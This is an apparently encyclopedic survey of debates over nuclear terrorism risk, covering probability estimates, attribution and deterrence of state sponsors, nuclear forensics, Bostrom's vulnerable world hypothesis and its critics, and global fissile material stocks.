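At the Wilson Center's *Book Launch* for his study, Michael Levi, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described a debate between "nuclear zealots", who are almost certain an attack will succeed, and "nuclear atheists", who put the chance close to zero. He wanted a third school of "pragmatic agnostics", who would treat an attack as unlikely and work to keep it that way.

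Levi (2009), in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, uses the same arithmetic as Mueller but draws a different lesson, that defences which each stop few plots can together stop most of them. If a plot has ten steps and a 90 per cent chance of success at each, it succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. If governments double the chance of stopping it at each step, from 10 to 20 per cent, it succeeds only about 11 per cent of the time.

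Levi argues that terrorists have to succeed at every stage of a plot, so defenders need to stop them only once. He therefore warns against rejecting a defence just because it would usually fail. For a series of separate plots, he accepts the point the Irish Republican Army made after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, that terrorists have to be lucky only once while their opponents have to be lucky always. He also proposes a "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", that what can go wrong might go wrong, and wants police and intelligence services to be ready to exploit plotters' mistakes and bad luck.

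Levi also argues that avoiding one defence can make a group more likely to fail elsewhere. A group that avoids hiring engineers because the police could notice is less likely to build a working device. If every such precaution halves the risk at one point and doubles it at another, the group can end up no better off. Levi therefore wants governments to plan policing, intelligence, border controls and the protection of material as one system. He still puts security at the source first, so his view extends Allison's.

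Weak defences could also discourage groups from trying. In *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of Levi's book, Potter writes that Levi draws on findings that many terrorist organisations are cautious about operations. Their members may be willing to die, but not for a plan that is likely to fail. Drug smugglers can lose much of their cargo and still profit, whereas a group with one device could lose it at a single checkpoint.

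Potter thinks the book's main weakness is that it leaves its practical proposals undeveloped. Levi tells governments to prepare for realistic threats as well as the worst case, but does not specify which threats are realistic or what an integrated defence would look like. Potter adds that Murphy's Law applies to governments too. Layers of defence can also fail together, for the same reason that Mueller's barriers may not be independent. If officials do not know that material is missing, the people running several of the defences may have nothing specific to look for.

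In Levi's view, then, governments have to act to keep the probability low. Mueller partly agrees, since he attributes the low odds to existing policies as well as to the difficulty of the task. To the extent that policies are responsible, the low odds are not a reason to abandon those policies.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, point out that published estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism differ by a factor of up to a billion, from Mueller's one in more than three billion to Allison's more than one in two. They describe both figures as annual probabilities, but Mueller's is for one attempt and Allison's is for a decade.

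Converting both estimates to annual probabilities narrows the gap only a little. Allison's 51 per cent over ten years is equivalent to about 7 per cent a year. At Bunn's assumed rate of 0.6 attempts a year, Mueller's lower figure becomes about one in six billion a year, so Allison's estimate is still about 400 million times higher. With Mueller's higher figure of one in a million per attempt, Allison's estimate is about 120,000 times higher.

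Much of the difference comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps, which turns modest disagreements about each step into enormous ones about the whole. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car accident from records of many previous accidents, but no such record exists to show which estimate for nuclear terrorism is closer, so analysts have to rely on judgement. Judgement can be useful where someone has experience of similar events, but Downes and Hobbs think the closest available cases are too different. They call this difference the "knowledge gap", and even a highly skilled analyst cannot close it.

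They therefore classify nuclear terrorism as a "virtual risk", the risk scholar John Adams's term for a danger that people know too little about to give it a meaningful probability. They compare it to an invasion by hostile aliens. Astronomers can count planets that might support life, but they learn almost nothing from this about whether anyone there could reach the Earth or would want to harm it.

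Downes and Hobbs also criticise event trees, which divide a plot into steps and multiply their probabilities. Analysts formalised this approach in the 1970s to study the safety of nuclear reactors, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). It suits machinery, which does not adapt to new safeguards as terrorists do. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations.

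Another problem is circular reasoning. To estimate how likely a group is to look for material on the black market, an analyst needs to understand its whole strategy, including its resources and beliefs about its other options. But the model is supposed to help explain that strategy. The US National Research Council made the same criticism of a government assessment of bioterrorism, arguing that the probabilities of adversaries' choices should be results of the analysis rather than inputs. Event trees also tend to treat all groups alike and assume a fixed sequence of steps, but real groups differ greatly and often change their plans.

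The comparison with aliens goes too far, because the decades without an attack do count against the most alarming forecasts. But 35 years without an attack would be expected whether the risk was one in a thousand a year or one in a billion, so the record does not support Mueller's numbers either.

Downes and Hobbs think analysts should keep using models, because building one forces people to state their assumptions. They can then see which assumptions they disagree about and look for evidence on those. Downes and Hobbs recommend using groups of experts rather than individuals, modelling different parts of the problem separately, and allowing for how terrorists and governments respond to each other. They also warn that any model can obscure whatever does not fit its structure.

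The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis noticed that Levi and Allison, while debating the probability of an attack, both said that the exact figure did not matter much. In *More Nuclear Terrorism*, he concludes that models of that probability are useful only for deciding how to divide resources between deterring, preventing and responding to attacks. Some of the models' conclusions hold for a wide range of inputs. For example, Bunn's case for guarding the material does not depend on how difficult the later steps are, although it assumes that groups will not respond by becoming much more capable.

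## The view that states decide, because they can be deterred

Some analysts think that governments' choices matter more than terrorists' plans, because a group can get a nuclear weapon or the material for one only through a state's complicity, failed controls or collapse, as the National Academies committee found in 2024. Complicity is a decision that a threat of punishment might prevent. Failed controls are usually closer to negligence, and a threat might make a government more careful, but after a collapse there may be no government left to threaten.

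Robert Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) argues for concentrating on states. Litwak, who worked on non-proliferation in the Clinton White House, thinks nobody can deter al-Qaeda or the Islamic State from wanting a bomb, but that the states that own the weapons and material are open to pressure. He expects the right policies towards those states to remove much of the danger.

### Why a government would keep its weapons to itself

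American officials have worried about secret nuclear attacks since early in the Cold War. Litwak recounts that intelligence analysts judged the Soviet Union capable of secretly setting off nuclear explosions in American ports in a 1950 estimate, and warned in a 1968 estimate that China might smuggle in a weapon. The CIA never thought such an attack likely, and Litwak found no evidence that the Soviet or Chinese government seriously considered one. After 2001, officials feared that a hostile government might give terrorists a bomb and deny all knowledge of it. This fear became a key justification for invading Iraq in 2003.

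*Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press 2013) argues that no sensible leader would do so. A leader who did not care about retaliation could attack directly, without trusting terrorists with such an important task. Any other leader would use terrorists only in the hope of staying anonymous, so the plan makes sense only if the sponsor has a good chance of never being identified.

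To estimate that chance, the two political scientists looked at how often investigators had identified the culprits in past attacks. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* reports that they used a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008. Their main results appear in two commentaries, Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013):

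| Attacks | Share with an identified culprit |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 40 to 45 per cent |
| Attacks that killed 0 to 4 people | 40 per cent |
| Attacks that killed more than 100 people | 73 per cent |
| Attacks that killed at least 10 people in the United States or a major ally | 97 per cent (36 of 37) |

Lieber and Press think governments solve deadlier attacks more often because they put more effort into investigating them. They expect a nuclear attack to lead to a larger investigation than any before it.

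Investigators would then have to trace the group to its sponsor. In *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center summary of their article, Lieber and Press argue that this would be easy. A government would entrust its survival only to a capable group it had worked with for years. For example, Pakistan would not rely on Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and Iran would not rely on the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Most groups have only one or two sponsors. When Lieber and Press wrote, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one, so the list of suspects was very short.

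Leah adds that a nuclear weapon would give the group far more power than a government could easily control. A government can limit a group's strength much better by supplying ordinary weapons. The group might have doubts too, since it could lose its sponsors if it carried out a nuclear attack.

### Whether conventional attacks are a fair guide

Lieber and Press had to rely on conventional attacks because no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon. In one respect, these attacks should be harder to trace than a nuclear attack because, as Leah points out, terrorists can get ordinary weapons from many places, but there are few sources of nuclear material.

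The 97 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests on only 37 attacks, and a true rate as low as about 86 per cent would be consistent with it. The figure also applies only to the United States and its major allies, which have unusually good intelligence services. Worldwide, more than a quarter of the attacks that killed over 100 people had no identified culprit.

Past attackers may also have tried less hard to hide than a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would. In a comment on *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), Lieber and Press's blog post about the article, a reader asked how many of the attributions depended on a group's own admission. Press did not answer the question, but he had already pointed out that American officials firmly attributed the 11 September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before it claimed them.

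More importantly, the 97 per cent is the chance of identifying the group. Lieber and Press have no comparable figure for the chance of identifying its sponsor, which they judge by reasoning about how sponsors behave. If investigators had a 90 per cent chance of tracing the sponsor once they had found the group, the overall chance of identifying the sponsor would be 87 per cent.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the victim identifies and punishes the sponsor, G the sponsor's gain if it escapes, and L its loss if it does not. The attack is worthwhile for the sponsor only if

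(1 − q) × G > q × L, or G/L > q/(1 − q)

The gain would have to be about 32 times the loss at 97 per cent, about seven times at 87 per cent and nearly three times at 73 per cent. Few leaders could value an anonymous attack that highly if failure meant losing power and probably their lives, so the argument still holds if the true rate is well below 97 per cent. It is weaker if a leader doubts that punishment would follow, or has little left to lose.

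Such doubts have some basis. A.Q. Khan, the founder of Pakistan's nuclear programme, ran a black-market network that supplied nuclear technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. American and British intelligence uncovered the network, but according to Litwak, Washington evidently decided not to punish Pakistan because it wanted the country's help against terrorism. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material. Litwak writes that North Korea provided Syria with a prototype reactor in 2007. The Bush administration took no military action, saying the intelligence was unreliable, although Israel bombed the site. The destruction of a city would provoke a much stronger reaction than either case did, but a leader could still conclude from them that the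 United States does not always punish the transfers it discovers.

North Korea also fits the argument about trusted partners poorly. Litwak considers it the one state that might plausibly sell a weapon to terrorists, and he quotes Michael Levi as saying that no other nuclear-armed government has a meaningful incentive to transfer one. A government selling for money would not need to choose an old ally. Identifying the attackers might then reveal little about the seller, so investigators would depend more on the nuclear material itself.

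### What nuclear forensics can establish

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of seized nuclear material or devices, or of the debris and signals from an explosion. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) explains that it can help determine where material came from, what has happened to it since, and how an exploded device was designed. Attribution also needs intelligence and police work, which the report's committee thought might be at least as important as the laboratory results.

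Analysts have to compare their measurements with samples and records of material from known producers to name a source. Press notes that pessimists about forensics point to gaps in this "library". The National Academies committee wanted the United States to learn more about foreign material, but considered a complete worldwide collection impossible and unnecessary. Understanding better how producers make their material would help analysts predict the characteristics of material they have never sampled.

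Even a perfect match identifies only who produced the material. The government might have given it away, but an employee might also have sold it, or a thief might have taken it years earlier. Forensics is therefore better at showing whose material it was than whether anyone in power decided to give it away.

Some data would be available within hours of an explosion, but the most sensitive measurements require central laboratories. The committee published no figure for how long a reliable answer would take. It reported that the process had become faster since 2010 and that officials wanted it faster still, because national leaders would have to make urgent decisions. A mistake made in haste could lead to war against the wrong country. Good forensics could prevent this by clearing an innocent suspect.

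American support for this work has been inconsistent. *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, an article in The National Interest, reports that a 2018 US counterterrorism strategy promised faster and more accurate attribution in order to deter sponsors. According to the National Academies committee, a Pentagon agency shifted its focus away from nuclear forensics that same year and ended its support for many research programmes, because the government's priorities had shifted towards Russia and China. Another agency later proposed much more money for the work.

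Lieber and Press think the debate pays too much attention to forensics, because attribution mostly comes from intercepted communications, informants, ordinary detective work and tips from allies. They also object when officials publicly lament the gaps in American forensics, since this might persuade an enemy that an anonymous attack could work. The 2021 committee thought a visibly capable forensics programme helps deter attacks, but admitted that nobody can measure the effect, because nobody knows which attacks it has prevented.

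### Whether threats work on a group with no territory

During the Cold War, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with retaliation. Deterrence by denial persuades an attacker that the attempt would fail, or takes away the means to attack. Litwak uses this distinction to organise policy on nuclear terrorism, and notes that most non-proliferation work, such as guarding material and controlling exports, is a form of denial.

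Punishment is hard to use against a group with no cities or army to threaten, but the National Academies committee argued in 2024 that the threat of punishment could still influence many groups. Suicide bombers may not fear death, but their leaders presumably want to survive and continue the struggle. The leaders may also worry that a nuclear attack would ruin their reputation. The exceptions are apocalyptic groups that would welcome retaliation.

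Denial should work on a wider range of groups. Levi's point that many terrorists avoid plots likely to fail should apply even to a group that hopes to bring about the end of the world, because it could not do that with a bomb the police had seized.

Holding territory makes a group easier to punish but also more capable. When the Islamic State controlled the Iraqi city of Mosul, it had access to engineers, laboratories and money on a scale comparable to a state's. Litwak wanted the United States and its partners to take that territory from the group. He accepted that this would not end the threat, but expected it to reduce the group's chances of acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

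The 2024 committee was somewhat reassured that groups without state sponsors, which are the hardest to deter, are also less likely to obtain nuclear material. A state is unlikely to give material to a group it does not sponsor. This is less reassuring about theft, which does not require a government's approval.

### Holding negligent governments liable

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted Lieber and Press's conclusion but thought it fairly obvious, since no sane government would hand a nuclear weapon to a group it did not control. It considered theft a much more realistic danger. In Bunn's illustrative model, the ten-year risk of an attack would fall only from 29 to 28 per cent if deterrence completely ruled out gifts and sales by states, and even that assumes groups did not try another route.

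Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* treats deliberate transfers and accidental losses differently. It discusses how to discourage governments from transferring weapons and how to encourage them to improve their security. Others would use threats for both purposes. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against a state whose poorly secured material terrorists had used. The reasoning is that the United States can reach the state even if it cannot reach the terrorists. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, has supported a similar idea, which Litwak calls "expanded deterrence".

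The threat is meant to make governments guard their material better. Litwak quotes the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who argued that Pakistan's government would hardly ignore another Khan if it expected the country to suffer for an attack with Pakistani material. Her argument depends on the government believing that investigators could trace the material.

Critics object that a government might then conceal a theft, because reporting it would mean admitting negligence, and the thieves might fail anyway without anyone finding out. But concealment would prevent other countries from helping with the search and make an attack more likely to succeed, so a government that took the danger seriously might still report the theft. One that shared Mueller's view of terrorists' chances, however, could easily decide that silence was safer. The doctrine could therefore lead governments to guard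 better against theft but make them less likely to warn others if one occurred.

The threat could also make a government unwilling to give help that the victim urgently needed. Litwak recounts that in 2009 the CIA intercepted a conversation between two Taliban leaders in Pakistan that seemed to show the group had acquired nuclear devices. It turned out to be a false alarm. If it had been real, American officials would have wanted Pakistan to tell them what was missing and whether there was more, but a government that feared retaliation would have had a reason to refuse.

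The threat of retaliation is also more believable against some countries than others. Litwak notes that the United States would not want to be committed to retaliating against Russia, which could respond with its own nuclear weapons. A doctrine credible only against weaker states would offer little protection against theft from the largest stockpiles.

American policy has avoided a clear commitment either way. The Bush administration turned its warning to North Korea into a general policy, which the Obama administration repeated in 2010. The policy threatened to hold "fully accountable" any state that supports or enables terrorists' efforts to get weapons of mass destruction, without specifying the response or whether negligence would count. Litwak favours this ambiguity because it puts pressure on careless governments without committing the United States to attack them, but he admits that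 threats can undermine cooperation. The United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, but Pakistan limited American access, partly because it feared that the United States might try to seize its weapons.

Decker (2011) describes a proposal to combine a library of nuclear samples with an agreed "gold standard" of security, and to distinguish states that met the standard from those that did not. A government that had taken proper care would then have less reason to hide a theft. Punishing concealment more severely than the theft itself would also reduce the incentive to hide one, because a government could protect itself by giving prompt warning.

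### Proxies and collapsing governments

All these threats depend on outsiders being able to tell what a government has decided. The 2024 National Academies committee thought this was becoming harder, because there is no sharp line between states and the armed groups they use. A government may tolerate a group, fund it in return for services, or command it directly. Keeping a distance lets the government deny responsibility, but also makes it easier to lose control of the group. The committee's example was the Wagner Group, a paramilitary organisation that Russia sponsored and then lost control of in June 2023.

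When a group has close ties to a government, it is easier to link that government to the group's attack but harder to know whether the government ordered it. A reader of Lieber and Press's blog post suggested that a sponsor could exploit this doubt by blaming a small, expendable part of its own security services. Press replied that no leader would risk everything on an enemy's mercy. The 2024 committee likewise thought that the risk of discovery would largely deter governments from delivering nuclear weapons through proxies.

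Press's reply is convincing about a leader who plans an attack, but it does not apply to officials who really act alone. Leah notes that Lieber and Press assume the material would come from a state rather than an individual like Khan. Litwak reports that two Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in August 2001. A threat against a country can influence such people only if their own government watches them closely.

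The list of suspects has also grown since 2013. By 2024, according to the National Academies committee, Iran was producing highly enriched uranium and had supported both Hezbollah and Hamas. Investigators could still use Lieber and Press's argument about trusted partners to look for a sponsor, but they could no longer assume that Pakistan was the only possible one.

Deterrence is hardest when a government is collapsing, because its leaders may already expect to lose power and their lives. Lieber and Press argue that a leader with no fear of retaliation would attack directly rather than transfer a weapon, but a collapsing government may no longer be able to attack. Press acknowledged that if Iran acquired a bomb and its government then fell, a rogue commander might get hold of it. He considered this a real danger, but outside the argument about deliberate transfers.

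Punishment could even cause such a collapse. Litwak suggests warning North Korea explicitly that transferring a weapon to terrorists could lead the United States to overthrow its government by non-nuclear means. The warning might deter a sale, but overthrowing the government would remove the people who control the remaining weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme used help instead of threats, but it depended on officials who still controlled the weapons and were willing to cooperate.

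## The view that safety rests on a fact of physics that could change

Securing material, relying on plots to fail and deterring governments all depend to some extent on highly enriched uranium and plutonium being hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb could have been made without them. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball and thinks no black ball has been drawn because of luck rather than wise policy.

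### "Easy nukes"

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist of the day, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This prompted Szilard to think of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs material that is very difficult to produce. In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard instead realises that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nobody knew in 1933 that this was impossible.

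Szilard first tries secrecy. He cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and each explanation spreads the secret. With Albert Einstein's help, he might convince President Roosevelt of the danger, and the United States might ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. But the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Employees would leak the secret, spies would take it abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves.

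Governments would struggle to remove the ingredients instead, because no civilisation can do without metal and pieces of glass would remain everywhere even after a ban. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic scenario, the survivors abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and with severe punishments for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can put together another bomb, and the danger returns if civilisation ever recovers.

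### How much the thought experiment proves

The other three views would give little reason to feel safe in such a world. There would be no stores of material to guard. Many of Mueller's 20 barriers would disappear, because they apply only if a group has to buy or steal its uranium and recruit a team to work with it. Lieber and Press's argument about sponsors would not apply to someone who needed nothing from a government.

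The thought experiment therefore comes close to proving that today's non-proliferation controls would fail if individuals could make nuclear weapons from everyday objects and even a tiny fraction of them wanted to. Those controls need a bottleneck, which the scarcity of fissile material provides. Bostrom also gives treaties and other anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for there being only nine nuclear-armed states. His account of abandoned cities and summary executions illustrates how badly things might go, but the story is not evidence that an easy route to a bomb exists.

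The laws of physics are fixed, but the difficulty of making weapons-grade material depends on the methods people know, so it could change. Bostrom warns that any technology for making the material with less energy or in a smaller plant would weaken an important barrier. He would prefer enrichment to become harder and more expensive, and doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for the danger. Such a technology would probably increase the number of governments able to build a bomb long before an individual could build one. That would be a serious problem for non-proliferation, but a much less sudden one than "easy nukes".

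The physicist Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy released by a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Nuclear weapons are therefore expensive for reasons other than the energy they release.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole planet alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a danger can stay hidden until people learn enough to cause it. A long history without an accident would be little reassurance, since inventors deliberately search for things that nature would almost never produce by chance.

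Nuclear scientists have made large mistakes too. Bostrom recalls that in 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Before an American test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15. Bostrom considers it lucky that the yield calculation was the wrong one, rather than the calculation about the atmosphere. The error is a reason for humility about new physics, but it is weak evidence for an undiscovered easy bomb, since people have studied nuclear reactions intensively for more than 80 years.

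### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's general claim is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
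- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

His threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a comparable economic collapse, is deliberately lower than extinction. He wanted a disaster bad enough that even people who distrust surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent one. As a share of world population, the death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. In the "easy nukes" case, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city to cause this, but they would not have to cooperate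 or even know of each other.

The argument therefore depends on how many such people there are. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He has no measurement and reasons from the diversity of human character. He points to hackers who cripple city services for money or out of curiosity, though he thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. If Allison is right that most terrorists lack organisational ability, the rarity of large terrorist attacks is little reassurance that the number is smaller, because an easy bomb would require hardly any such ability.

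Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen also takes it seriously, although he notes that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. Even the discovery of a cheap doomsday device would not establish that disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen uses the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the rough opposite, the view that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He complains that many technologists assume it without argument.

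### Policing everyone

Bostrom considers several milder remedies before policing. He thinks stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Restricting materials works well against some threats, but not when the ingredients are already widely available. Deterrence cannot stop people who do not care what happens to them.

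Changing people's motives would also have a limited effect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing users it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It could be one, a hundred or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the possibilities span three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual makes a difference in 0.3/6 to 0.3/3 of cases, which is 5 to 10 per cent.

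The remaining option is to stop people before they act, which would require extraordinarily reliable policing. If 8,000 people each made one attempt to destroy a city, a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let about 80 succeed. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an official to anything suspicious, and the official can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, he estimates that covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output.

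Policing within countries would not be enough if some governments refused to do it, because a worldwide disaster could start in one unwatched country. It would also do little to restrain governments themselves. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike", a change in technology that lets whichever nuclear power attacks first escape retaliation. Each side would then have a strong reason to attack before the other did. A global authority could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect those states as intrusively as necessary. In his argument, a single dominant superpower could also fill this role by imposing the rules on everyone else.

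He doubts that governments could build all this after a dangerous discovery, when they might have only days or hours. They could build the surveillance system beforehand and leave most of it switched off, but he concedes that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the information they need.

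Bostrom also acknowledges that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that majorities could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, no rival state would be left to demonstrate a better alternative. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them overall.

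### Doubts about the trend and the cure

The economist Robin Hanson objects to that omission in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about the paper. He argues that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger governance should look equally hard for new disadvantages. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become far more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

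This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been drifting steadily towards "easy nukes". It is weaker evidence against the possibility of a sudden discovery, since nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from any data series from before 1938. Kelly's and Sandberg's remarks also predate AI systems that can supply expert technical help.

Hanson also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, because equally extreme scenarios could support less governance, and nobody knows how to weigh one such scenario against another. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds that a world government might decay or lead civilisation to destroy itself. He had taken comfort in the incompetence of existing forms of government, because it would probably keep a world government from lasting long. A more capable world government that pursued the wrong goals would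 be harder to escape.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think that proposals like Bostrom's could help create the dystopias they are meant to prevent. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to take powers that they then keep. Nuclear weapons are one of their examples, because the threat of sudden war was the justification for giving the American president sole authority to launch a strike, which made one person able to cause a catastrophe. They also report that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This puts the burden of proof on those who expect Bostrom's system to work, though it does not show that the system would fail, because American surveillance has been much less intrusive than his necklaces.

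Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call surveillance his "preferred solution". Someone commenting on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often misread him this way. Bostrom's case for surveillance is conditional, and he says its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. But officials might not keep that condition. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only a possibility of future harm. A government can deal with a threat and then relax, but the risk from new inventions never ends, because the next one might always be dangerous. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would make the decisions and call its own interests those of humanity.

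Surveillance could increase the number of people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism turns some people against humanity, so oppressive policing would create more would-be destroyers and then a demand for more policing. The main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect is unknown. Ćirković also finds the urn too crude a model of invention, and proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can avoid the dangerous ones. A good map would be useful, but it could also help the people it is meant to stop. Bostrom notes that research into risks can reveal dangerous information.

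Nielsen is not convinced that any benefit would justify Bostrom's system and suspects there are other solutions, though he does not yet know which is most promising. He offers no design of his own, but he asks as a research question whether surveillance could detect catastrophic plots while protecting liberty at least as well as today's laws do. He sees room for improvement because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives.

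### Weapons without a scarce material

Biological weapons are the closest real comparison, because inspectors would have no material like enriched uranium to track. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much material a state has and visit the relatively few plants able to make it. Living organisms reproduce, so measuring quantities is of little use, and a great many laboratories work with them for legitimate reasons.

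The amount of harm each weapon can do also matters. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make one small, bulky nuclear device in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive then, although well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to end within a few years. Controls that stop most attempts might therefore be tolerable for such nuclear devices but useless against such a disease.

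If a weapon needs no scarce material, regulators have to control people, equipment and services instead. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biologists and stricter rules requiring suppliers to know their customers. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers do not own the machines. This would create an artificial bottleneck, which would last only as long as governments everywhere enforced it and nobody found a way around the companies.

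Existing rules fall well short of this. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened access to dangerous pathogens, and employers and federal agencies now vet the people who handle them. Bostrom identifies two weaknesses in such schemes. They are not coordinated globally, so someone can look for a country with laxer rules, and they concentrate on samples of organisms, while the main security concern is increasingly information and technology.

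Information is much harder to control than uranium. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, but Bostrom finds that most sciences have neither the rules nor the culture for such secrecy. Scientists' debate over whether to withhold some bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

Biology offers better prospects for defence than nuclear weapons do. Bostrom recommends investing in disease monitoring, public health and air filtration, but thinks there may never be an adequate protective technology against nuclear explosions. Nielsen adds that a pathogen's danger depends partly on people's existing immunity, so it is not fixed by the laws of nature. Controls might also need to work only for a limited time. Bostrom thinks that if a dangerous technique at first required specialist training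 and equipment, screening the few people able to use it could reduce the risk for several years, while others prepared defences for when anyone could use it.

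## How well weapons-usable material is guarded

Allison and Bunn hold that the security of weapons-usable material determines the risk. To test this view, it helps to know how much material exists, who protects it and how much has gone missing.

### How much there is

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, publishes widely used estimates of the world's stock of weapons-usable material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) puts the total at about 1,810 tonnes at the beginning of 2025, excluding material still inside used reactor fuel.

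| Material (tonnes) | Total | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Under international inspection or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 1,100 | 140 | about 8 |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 430 | 165 |

IPFM counts material as unavailable for weapons if it comes from outside a weapons programme, or if a government has undertaken not to use it in weapons. The 140 tonnes of unavailable uranium therefore include some military material, such as fuel set aside for naval reactors. Weapons programmes hold most of the uranium, but most of the plutonium is outside them, largely because several countries extract it from the used fuel of power stations.

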